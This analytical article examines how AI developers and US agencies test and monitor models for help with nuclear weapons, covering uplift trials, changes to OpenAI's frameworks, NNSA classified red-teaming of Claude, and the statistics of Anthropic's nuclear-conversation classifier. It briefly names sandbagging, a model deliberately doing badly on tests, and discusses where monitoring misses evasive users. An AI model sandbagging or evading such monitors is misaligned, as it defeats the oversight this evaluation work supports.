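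No controlled trial of nuclear uplift is publicly known. The most obvious obstacle is that no responsible organisation would let volunteers handle plutonium or build a device. Biologists can often substitute a harmless organism that requires much the same skills, but a nuclear trial would have to use written plans or harmless engineering exercises. A person who does well at those has completed only a small part of a weapons project, probably the part that is easiest to put into words.

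Secrecy is a problem even for a written exercise. If a volunteer made real progress, the government might classify the work at once, as it did Dobson and Selden's. The organisers would need secure rooms and judges with security clearances, and they would have to tell volunteers from the public that they might not be allowed to keep or discuss their own notes.

Success would also be rare, so trials would have to be very large. If 5% of the comparison group succeeds at a task, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. If only 1% succeeds, it needs about 2,300 in each group for the same chance of detecting a doubling. The organisers could choose an easier task, but it would be less like the threat they are worried about.

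Publishing a clearly positive result would reveal which model to use, so the organisers of a trial would probably keep it secret. The absence of a published trial is therefore weak evidence that nobody has run one.

The closest thing on record to a controlled trial of AI assistance with nuclear weapons is the Nth Country Experiment, which somewhat resembles the control group, the participants who work without AI. Repeating it with AI might show whether work that took three years now takes less time. But the participants would again have to be physicists, so the experiment would still not test how much AI helps non-experts.

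### OpenAI's tests after o1

OpenAI's system card for deep research, published in February 2025, lists two nuclear and radiological tests. One is the set of 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects relevant to non-proliferation. The other consists of difficult questions about expert and tacit knowledge, using unclassified but potentially sensitive information. The list includes no equivalent of the experts' conversations from the o1 test.

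OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. It said this assessment was limited by what it could test, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the involvement of the US Department of Energy. It also noted that fissile material and the plants for making it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. These obstacles do reduce the risk, but they are not evidence about the model's abilities, since a model could give excellent advice to someone who has no plutonium.

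Two months later, OpenAI changed its rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an announcement of 15 April, divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories and research categories. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. These have regular tests and capability thresholds, and a model that crosses a threshold must have stronger protections. Nuclear and radiological capabilities, which used to share a category with biology and chemistry, became a research category, meaning that OpenAI would study the danger but set no threshold for it.

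The cards changed accordingly. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, assesses those models against the three tracked categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card*, from December 2025, updates a research category, but that category is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The September 2026 card for Astra rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement, but gives no nuclear rating.

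OpenAI may well test its models' nuclear knowledge without publishing the results. Outsiders can follow the models' biology scores in some detail but not their nuclear knowledge, so the public cannot tell whether the February 2025 conclusion still holds.

### Why nuclear risk became a research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a capability:

1. There is a plausible route from the AI to severe harm.
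2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that the same actor could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

A nuclear explosion in a city would cause severe and immediate harm. OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but its description of research categories indicates the likely one. Some of these categories are abilities, such as sandbagging, that could undermine protections against other dangers. The others need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Nuclear assistance is not a way of undermining protections, so the main reason is probably that it is hard to measure. It may also fail the criterion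 of newness, if a capable group could already have succeeded without AI.

A framework that leaves out risks nobody can measure will tend to emphasize those that are easiest to test, even though being hard to measure doesn't make a risk less dangerous. The omission is understandable because the framework has to lead to decisions, and a threshold is of little use if no test can show that a model has crossed it.

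The framework defines the nuclear capability broadly, as making a nuclear threat possible, greatly speeding one up, or helping someone gain access to one, in each case without being detected. The definition therefore includes time, material and concealment as well as knowledge, and it does not specify a kind of actor. OpenAI's two question sets deal mostly with knowledge, and the company has no agreed sign that a model has reached the capability. If a model did reach it, the company says it would strengthen protections and consider further steps in consultation with the US government, bearing in mind the rules on classified information.

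OpenAI's High threshold for biology, by contrast, is fairly specific. A model reaches it by giving meaningful help to "novice" actors who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more than many non-experts have. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This is a demanding standard for the company because it counts everything AI has added since then, not just the effect of the latest release.

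In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI's April 2025 change downgraded and excluded key areas of risk. The objection applies best to persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework altogether. Nuclear risk stayed on the list, but without the commitments that come with a tracked category.

### The 2026 framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the foundation for how the company handles the most serious risks. The new one puts nuclear risk back under the general heading of CBRN and explains in some detail, for the first time, why the company treats it differently. OpenAI says that a working nuclear weapon requires substantial, classified information and that there are large physical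 barriers, including access to fissile material. It therefore concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

The part about physical barriers agrees with almost every other source, but the part about information is more doubtful. The National Academies see no shortage of open information about crude devices, and Dobson and Selden produced a credible design without secret documents. Governments keep much about modern weapons secret, but this secrecy protects less against a crude device. The stronger argument for testing in a classified setting is that testers could check a model's answers and write down what they find.

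The framework sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. In Tier 1, a model offers little more than a search engine or gives minor help to experts. In Tier 2, it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In Tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (the framework's example is a biological agent), or it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without people.

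OpenAI's document has a heading that includes the word "nuclear" but sets no nuclear threshold, so a model that gave a novice meaningful help with a nuclear device would not fit easily into any tier. Tier 2 is worded to cover only biology and chemistry, and a crude nuclear device is not a new threat in the sense of Tier 3. OpenAI could still use its judgement, and the document describes the final decision as holistic. OpenAI also promises to keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks with national security experts.

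OpenAI's approaches to biology and nuclear assistance differ most where the evidence is uncertain. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a biology threshold, it sometimes treated the model as if it had and applied stronger protections. Astra, for example, exceeded the warning level on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy. OpenAI gave it the High rating as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might change this. For nuclear assistance, uncertainty was probably the reason OpenAI set no threshold. OpenAI could reply that plutonium is much harder to get than biological materials, so it can be less cautious about nuclear knowledge. That is reasonable as long as plutonium remains hard to get.

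Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the older framework. OpenAI is doing so because of cyber risk, after Astra came close to the critical threshold. The Astra card came out about two weeks after the report and still used the three tracked categories of 2025.

### Other developers

The other large developers also focus on biology and chemistry. The bluntest statement is in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025).

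| Developer | Document | Treatment of nuclear assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 | Both concern chemical and biological weapons only |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 version | One CBRN category covers all four kinds of weapon |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 version | Thresholds for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, none for nuclear |
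| xAI | Grok 4 card, August 2025 | No evaluation of nuclear or radiological capabilities |

Anthropic's current thresholds have narrower names than its earlier ones, which used the label CBRN, but the company has worked with the NNSA on tests of nuclear assistance. Google DeepMind's wording would in principle allow a nuclear result to trigger stronger protections, but only if someone runs the test. Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, which may help explain why the two companies' lists are similar.

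xAI says openly that it does not evaluate nuclear capabilities. It refers to the strong existing regimes against proliferation and judges that its models generally pose a low risk of enabling malicious use. This is a version of the argument about material, and it has the merit of being clear. Still, the existing controls say nothing about what Grok knows. They also grew up in a world where a group with stolen material would still have needed to find people who knew what to do with it. If AI made such people less necessary, the controls on material would have to carry more of the weight, and a company that does no tests would not be in a position to warn anybody.

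### Should biology come first?

The case for putting biology first is strong. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it concentrates on biological and chemical threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. In the simple model of barriers, the effect of better knowledge on the risk is proportional to *m*, the chance of obtaining the material. Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 0.1 for a biological weapon and 0.001 for a nuclear one, and that everything else is equal. The same improvement in knowledge then adds a hundred times as many expected biological attacks as nuclear ones. A nuclear attack would have to do a hundred times as much harm as a biological one for the two risks to warrant equal attention.

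A company with a limited number of specialists will probably learn more from another biology study than from a nuclear one that it is not allowed to finish. Biology has tests that work, including trials with volunteers. Differences in harm seem unlikely to justify choosing the nuclear study instead. A nuclear explosion in a major city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but some diseases can spread around the world, and OpenAI thinks a highly dangerous new biological agent could cause millions of deaths.

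The main weakness of this argument is that it depends on *m*, which AI developers do not control. A group that receives material from a government, or a state that makes its own, faces a much smaller barrier than the formula assumes, so better knowledge could matter a good deal to them. The American plan to give surplus plutonium to private companies might also raise or lower *m* in the next few years. If *m* rose, developers would want to know immediately how capable their models were, and a company that had stopped testing would have to restart.

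The published evidence is also quickly becoming outdated. Deep research ran on an early version of o3. On one set of virology questions, about four in five experts score below 31%, and Astra scored almost 56%. It would be surprising if models had improved this much in biology and hardly at all in nuclear engineering, but there are no public scores to check this against.

Setting priorities makes most sense for expensive work such as laboratory trials. A set of 222 nuclear questions already exists, and testing each new model on it would take very little time or money compared with the other work that goes into a system card. If scores stayed flat from model to model, that would support the decision to concentrate on biology, while a sharp rise would be a reason to ask the government for a closer look.

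The strongest objection to such a score is that it might not mean much. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer measure improvement, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its biology tests for this reason. Harder nuclear questions would come closer to information that is secret or ought to be. A high score might also frighten people without good cause, since past state programmes suggest that knowing the textbook answers was not the hardest part of building a weapon.

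These are good reasons not to rely on the questions alone, but they don't justify dropping nuclear tests from public view. OpenAI claims only that the risk cannot be fully studied without classified information, so studying part of it may still be possible. For instance, a trial could test whether a model helps beginners work out why a piece of ordinary engineering work failed. This requires no secret information, and past weapons programmes seem to have lacked that kind of practical help. The trial could use harmless tasks, a proper comparison group and people with no technical training. It would not show that anybody could build a bomb, but it would show better than multiple-choice questions how much AI adds to a beginner's knowledge.

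A company cannot check by itself whether a model's answers about secret aspects of nuclear weapons are right, so it needs people who are allowed to know the answers.

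## Government tests that use classified information

Some US government employees know the right answers to questions about nuclear weapons, but secrecy rules limit what they can tell a company. The NNSA and Anthropic have worked around this by having government officials test the models in private.

### Why a company cannot mark the answers

As with o1, a developer without access to classified information may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about closely guarded weapons work is correct or invented. A correct answer might be a reason to withhold the model, while an invented one would mislead anyone who relied on it.

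A government weapons expert might be able to tell within a minute whether a model's answer is correct, but saying so would confirm a secret. Saying that an answer is wrong also reveals information, because it rules out a possibility. A yes or no on each of ten answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, while a single yes or no on all ten together distinguishes only two. An agency therefore has good reason to give a developer one overall verdict, even though that is the least useful kind for fixing a model.

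Official reactions can be informative too. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work, which showed that officials took it seriously but did not reveal whether the device would have worked.

A developer that trains a model only on public text still cannot rule out that the model could piece together classified information. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data, and it told agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify.

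Hiring people with security clearances helps a little. OpenAI has some, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. But a cleared researcher who learns that an answer is right is not allowed to tell uncleared colleagues, who may be training the next model. It is more practical to give the model to the people who hold the secrets and let them decide what they can safely report back.

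### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. The testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the models for purposes such as developing weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the project public in November 2024, when the pilot was due to run until February 2025.

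Anthropic later described the project as a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff and said the evaluations were continuing. Neither account names a model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is not publicly known whether the NNSA has tested the much stronger models Anthropic has released since.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the tests were sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations for their own testing. The two accounts also leave out the number of testers, the kind of user they had in mind, the baseline, and whether Claude's normal protections were on. Officials could hardly publish the questions, but they could publish most of these other details without revealing anything about a weapon.

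Through the project, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier. Officials had found that they could describe dangerous conversations without saying which answers are right. The list doesn't show how Claude performed, because the NNSA might have written much the same list after testing a weak model or a strong one.

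### Other developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

No comparable account of NNSA testing is publicly known for any other developer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with a different body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

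OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models for national security risks before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed later, and their agreements support testing in classified environments, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST has said the tests will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on that list. This fits the 2024 memorandum, which gave the institute the unclassified tests of most dangers but reserved nuclear risk for the Department of Energy.

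Nuclear expertise could still reach CAISI through its interagency task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). That November, the Department of Energy (2024) announced that the group would bring together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. It included representatives from ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, the task force had participants from more than ten agencies (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The Energy and Commerce departments also have a standing agreement to work together on testing AI models (Department of Energy, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024).

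Nuclear specialists belong to the same group as the people who test models from several companies. They may well have tested those models for nuclear assistance, but an outsider can confirm this only for the two Claude models.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

President Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It gave the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, three tasks with deadlines:

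| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after receiving it at a suitable classification level |
| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Report to the President on the findings, any corrective action needed, and whether the test methods were adequate |

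The department was to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, with automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers and a secure way to bring models in. The tests could use Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets) and classified information about threats, neither of which a company has. The testers also had to try models after further training or other changes that might improve their performance, since people who download an open-weight model can make such changes themselves.

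The two large gaps were that developers did not have to take part and that the task did not include a public report. Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, but only as far as secrecy rules allowed.

All three deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025 and told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI. It is not publicly known whether the department met the deadlines. The memorandum remained formally in force until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it.

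The public text of the new memorandum does not require anyone to test models for nuclear risk. It directs the Energy Department, among others, to help companies secure their most advanced AI, possibly through joint red-team exercises. Its other testing provisions mostly concern whether the government's own systems work reliably. A classified annex was due in early September 2026 and could contain a nuclear task.

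The administration's other directive of that month, an executive order on AI security, does set up a classified testing process. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both documents as a move towards a more cautious, custodial approach. However, the order's caution mainly concerns hacking. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies in charge assess a model's advanced cyber capabilities and use them to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A model unusually good at nuclear engineering but ordinary at hacking would presumably not qualify. Participation is voluntary here too. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies have joined.

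As far as the public record shows, the 2024 instruction no longer stands. The NNSA may well still be testing models, since it started testing Claude six months before the memorandum existed. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* says that the department leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. But the obligation to finish a test within 30 days and report to the President every year has gone, and an agency can more easily drop voluntary work when money is short or its relations with a company worsen.

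### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened in early 2026 over the limits that Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models. An Anthropic executive had alarmed the Pentagon by asking the defence contractor Palantir whether Anthropic's technology had been used in a raid. Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval. A senior official told Axios that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was "close" to cutting ties with the company, according to Scientific American.

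No public evidence shows whether the dispute affected the NNSA's tests. The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so a dispute with the Pentagon would not necessarily affect it. Some classified cooperation did continue. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), a US official said in June 2026 that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, and that the model had found some within hours. That same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models.

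That is mildly encouraging for the nuclear work, but the government would find it easier to let nuclear tests lapse. A model that finds security flaws in government computers is useful to the agency testing it, whereas a test of nuclear misuse mostly produces a warning or nothing.

The White House's 2026 memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum names no company, and it allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The NNSA could therefore probably keep testing such a company's models, if the company still wanted to send them.

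### The criticisms in WIRED

In October 2025, WIRED reported two criticisms of the NNSA project. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued that if the NNSA probed a model that had not learned from sensitive nuclear material, the results do not show that its probes were comprehensive. Such a model may have had nothing to reveal, however thorough the probes were.

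This objection matters less if the NNSA wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was dangerous, because a model with nothing to reveal is a good result, whatever the reason. The objection is much stronger if Anthropic wants to use the same probes, or protections based on them, for later models that know more. The probes could miss something those models reveal, and the earlier result would have given no sign of that gap.

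The usual remedy is a positive control, a test on a case where the tester already knows the thing is present. The NNSA could train a copy of a model on sensitive material inside a secure facility and check whether the agency's tests drew that material out. The 2024 memorandum called for tests on modified models and allowed the use of Restricted Data, which comes close to asking for a positive control. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA did anything like this with Claude.

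Anthropic told WIRED that much of its safety work consists of building systems that can identify future risks, and that the classifier was an example. This is a good reason for the government to test a model that probably isn't dangerous, but it doesn't really answer Khlaaf, because protections meant for future models need comprehensive probes more than any others. A better reply is that, according to Anthropic, NNSA experts curated the list of indicators. If they relied on their own knowledge of weapons work as well as on what Claude told them, the list could cover subjects Claude knew nothing about, though nobody can tell how well it does so without seeing it.

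Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, made the more modest request that Anthropic explain in more detail which risk it was worried about. In its account, the company refers to "dangerous technical knowledge" and national security but doesn't specify whether the person asking is a lone non-expert, a well-funded group or an engineer in a state programme. Testers should look for different things in each case, since secrets about advanced weapons would matter far more to a state than to a beginner. Anthropic could specify this without revealing any secrets, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving it out.

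### What an outsider can infer

When the findings are secret, the public sees only what the company does afterwards. Releasing the model as planned is some evidence that the test went well, but weaker evidence than it may seem.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model gives serious help with nuclear weapons, that the NNSA would notice this 80% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the NNSA published its verdict, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to

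(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that the verdict is secret, and that a bad one would lead to a visible delay or restriction only half the time. A dangerous model would then show no outward sign of trouble with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and an outsider who sees nothing unusual can only conclude that the chance is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%.

The government may have learned a lot from the test while the public learned rather little. The gap depends on how visibly the company responds to bad news, so it would be wider for a company that could fix a problem quietly. If Khlaaf is right that the probes may have missed things, the 80% figure is also too high.

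If the government published only the good results, people could infer that a model with no published result had done badly, and anyone seeking help with a nuclear weapon would know which model to use. To prevent that inference, an agency has to publish every verdict or none. Publishing none is easier and also spares the company embarrassment.

Officials could still publish information about the test itself, such as the model versions, the dates, the kind of user and baseline the testers assumed, and whether they used a positive control. Auditors or congressional staff with the right clearances could read the findings and say publicly whether the methods were sound, without revealing what the NNSA found. The 2024 memorandum required such a statement about methods, but only for the President.

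The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a wider version of the same difficulty. In February 2026 the federation held a roundtable on AI in nuclear forces with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants repeatedly raised the problem that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers don't understand nuclear operations. The federation suggests regular channels for sharing information among agencies, companies, national laboratories and outside experts. The roundtable was mainly about military systems, but the NNSA's list of indicators is a small working example of such a channel.

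### Commercial models inside the weapons laboratories

The laboratories that know how to judge an AI model's nuclear knowledge also use such models in their own work. In that work, unlike in a misuse test, they want the model to be as helpful as possible to the people who are allowed to do it.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it would give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its latest models. One model, o1 or a closely related one, would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as protecting the power grid and treating disease. But it also said its models would support a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons, with OpenAI staff who hold security clearances reviewing the uses, as Engadget reported.

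Anthropic has made Claude available at Livermore. It also has a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. The partnership covers energy, biology and scientific productivity, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention work on weapons.

The NNSA is more open about its side of the programme. Its head, Brandon Williams, told an industry audience that his job was "to run the dark side" of the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He also said that the government can no longer lead in AI because industry spends so much more, and that agencies must use commercial cloud services to keep up.

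An early product is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. NNSA (2026) credits AI, supercomputers and additive manufacturing (3D printing) with taking it from design to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual. This suggests some uplift for experts, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the savings in time and money came from AI. It is even weaker evidence about non-experts, who lack a weapons laboratory's staff, data and machines.

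Participants in the federation's roundtable thought that using AI in research and development may be less dangerous than using it to support decisions in a nuclear crisis. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West, is more critical of military AI in general. It warns of a "race to the bottom" in how the government judges the risks of such models, and argues that they should meet the same established standards as other critical defence systems. The two views are compatible, since using AI in research can be less dangerous than using it in a crisis and still lack proper checks.

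The arrangement also makes the Energy Department a customer and research partner of companies whose models it may have to judge. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that the laboratories remain central to the American nuclear deterrent, so tying AI companies to them affects national security as well as science. Laboratory staff probably learn more about what a model can do from daily use than they would from a short test. But officials may be reluctant to declare a model dangerous when their own scientists depend on it. There is no evidence that this has influenced a result, but because the results are secret, evidence would probably be missing even if it had.

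### Who may hold a model exposed to secret data

A commercial model can be exposed to secret information through conversation or training. If a cleared scientist types secret information into a conversation, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change. The laboratory has to protect the record of the conversation, but the model itself is no more sensitive than before. If the laboratory trains the model further on secret documents, however, the weights may then contain secrets from them. Nobody can reliably inspect the weights and certify that a particular secret is absent, so the cautious course is to treat the whole model as classified.

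The company that built the original could then take back the new version, or study why it behaves as it does, only through cleared staff in an approved facility. Restricted Data brings further legal limits. The NNSA has begun to build places where such a model could run. FedScoop reports that it has worked with Amazon Web Services to set up its first cloud environment authorised to process secret and Restricted Data. A private company is therefore already helping to provide the computers, though it may not see what is on them.

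Deciding who may use the model is harder. Security rules normally let people see only the secrets they need for their work. Officials can enforce this for documents by locking some away, but a model trained on many documents can combine them to answer a question nobody foresaw, and someone entitled to one part might draw out another. The problem will grow if agencies share models widely. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of data and models that people can reach from several separate secure networks. The public text does not specify whether the exchanges would include models trained on nuclear secrets.

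Stealing a model trained on nuclear secrets would also be worse than stealing a document, because the model could explain the contents and answer questions about them. Past weapons programmes that had blueprints often lacked that kind of help. This is a reason not to train models on nuclear secrets without a strong reason, even as a positive control. A laboratory that trained a copy of its model this way to check its probes would probably do best to delete the copy afterwards and keep only the documents, which it already knows how to guard.

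## Filters and monitoring on deployed AI systems

Once a model is in public use, its developer can see what people ask it, block answers and close accounts. In 2025 Anthropic began running the classifier it had built from the NNSA's risk indicators on part of Claude's traffic. The test results look very good, but they come from a small set of artificial conversations. They are also easy to misread. Very few people who discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot are likely to want a bomb, so most of the conversations the classifier flags could be harmless even if its error rate is low.

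### Building the classifier

The classifier labels ongoing conversations as concerning or benign. Testing it was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

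This avoids much of the difficulty of grading a model's answers, because officials only had to judge whether a conversation was worrying. But the classifier and its test are both based on material from the NNSA, so if officials overlooked some kind of misuse, it would probably be missing from both, and the test score would not drop.

The score could also be too high if the prompts in the final test had guided revisions to the classifier. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic does not say whether it kept some prompts back for the final test.

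### What the test figures mean

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in the synthetic test and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the items correctly.

Together these figures show how much of the test consisted of harmful items, which Anthropic doesn't state. The only errors were harmful items that the classifier missed, so if *h* is the harmful share,

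1 − 0.962 = *h* × (1 − 0.948), which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the items were harmful (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding). The share in real traffic must be far lower.

The number of items is less certain. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* mentions more than 300 synthetic prompts, but it isn't clear that the published percentages come from exactly that set. If there were 300 items, the results would have looked roughly like this:

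| Assuming 300 items | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Getting 81 benign conversations right is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the classifier never makes this kind of mistake. The same calculation as for OpenAI's 42 conversations with o1 gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the false-positive rate *p*:

(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.036.

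The true false-positive rate could therefore be as high as about 3.6%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would have had a 44% chance of wrongly flagging none in this test. The true detection rate probably lies between 91% and 97% for conversations like those in the test.

The accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of harmful and benign items, although Anthropic put it near the top of its announcement. With equal numbers of each, the classifier would have scored 97.4%. If only one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

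### Why most flags could be wrong

When misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate produces many more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning. This is an assumption, since no figure is public. A million nuclear conversations would then include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them if it did as well as in the test. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate:

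| Assumed false-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags would be on innocent people. The published test is far too small to tell these four rates apart. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign conversations without a false positive.

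The result also depends heavily on how common misuse is assumed to be. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 9% of flags would be correct if one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning. If only one in 100,000 were concerning, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

A classifier can still be useful when most of its flags are wrong. In the 1% case, it narrows a million conversations to about 10,000, of which about one in 100 is concerning, compared with one in 10,000 of the full million. That is enough reason to look more closely at a flagged conversation, but far from enough to close an account or call the police.

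### What happened in real use

Anthropic describes the deployed classifier as an experimental addition to its protections. The classifier monitors an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic says it performs well there. The company's account of the deployment includes two examples but no rates.

In the first example, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second stage, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviewed groups of flagged conversations together and correctly identified the ones about the news as harmless.

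These false flags probably weren't spread evenly over time. If a crisis leads many people to ask a chatbot similar questions, the false flags will come in a cluster, so a rate measured in a quiet month would be too low for a busy one. Reviewers may also have the least time to spare in a busy month.

The second stage can greatly reduce the number of false flags. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it dismisses 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 10,000 or so false flags would fall to about 100, and 90 of the 95 correct ones would remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the system would miss a few more real cases. Anthropic has not published error rates for the second stage, so it is unknown how close the real system comes to this.

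In the other example, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This shows that the system worked on live traffic without special preparation. But people who write deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than people who are trying to look innocent, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these prompts there were.

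Neither example shows how much the classifier misses. Staff discover false flags when they review them, but a missed conversation looks like any other unflagged one. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would find few misses. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier misses 5.2% of those, staff would have to read about 190,000 conversations to find one miss. It would be more practical to insert known test conversations into the traffic and count how many the classifier flags, as the red-teamers did by accident. Anthropic could do this regularly and publish the results, though they would cover only the kinds of misuse that its testers had thought of.

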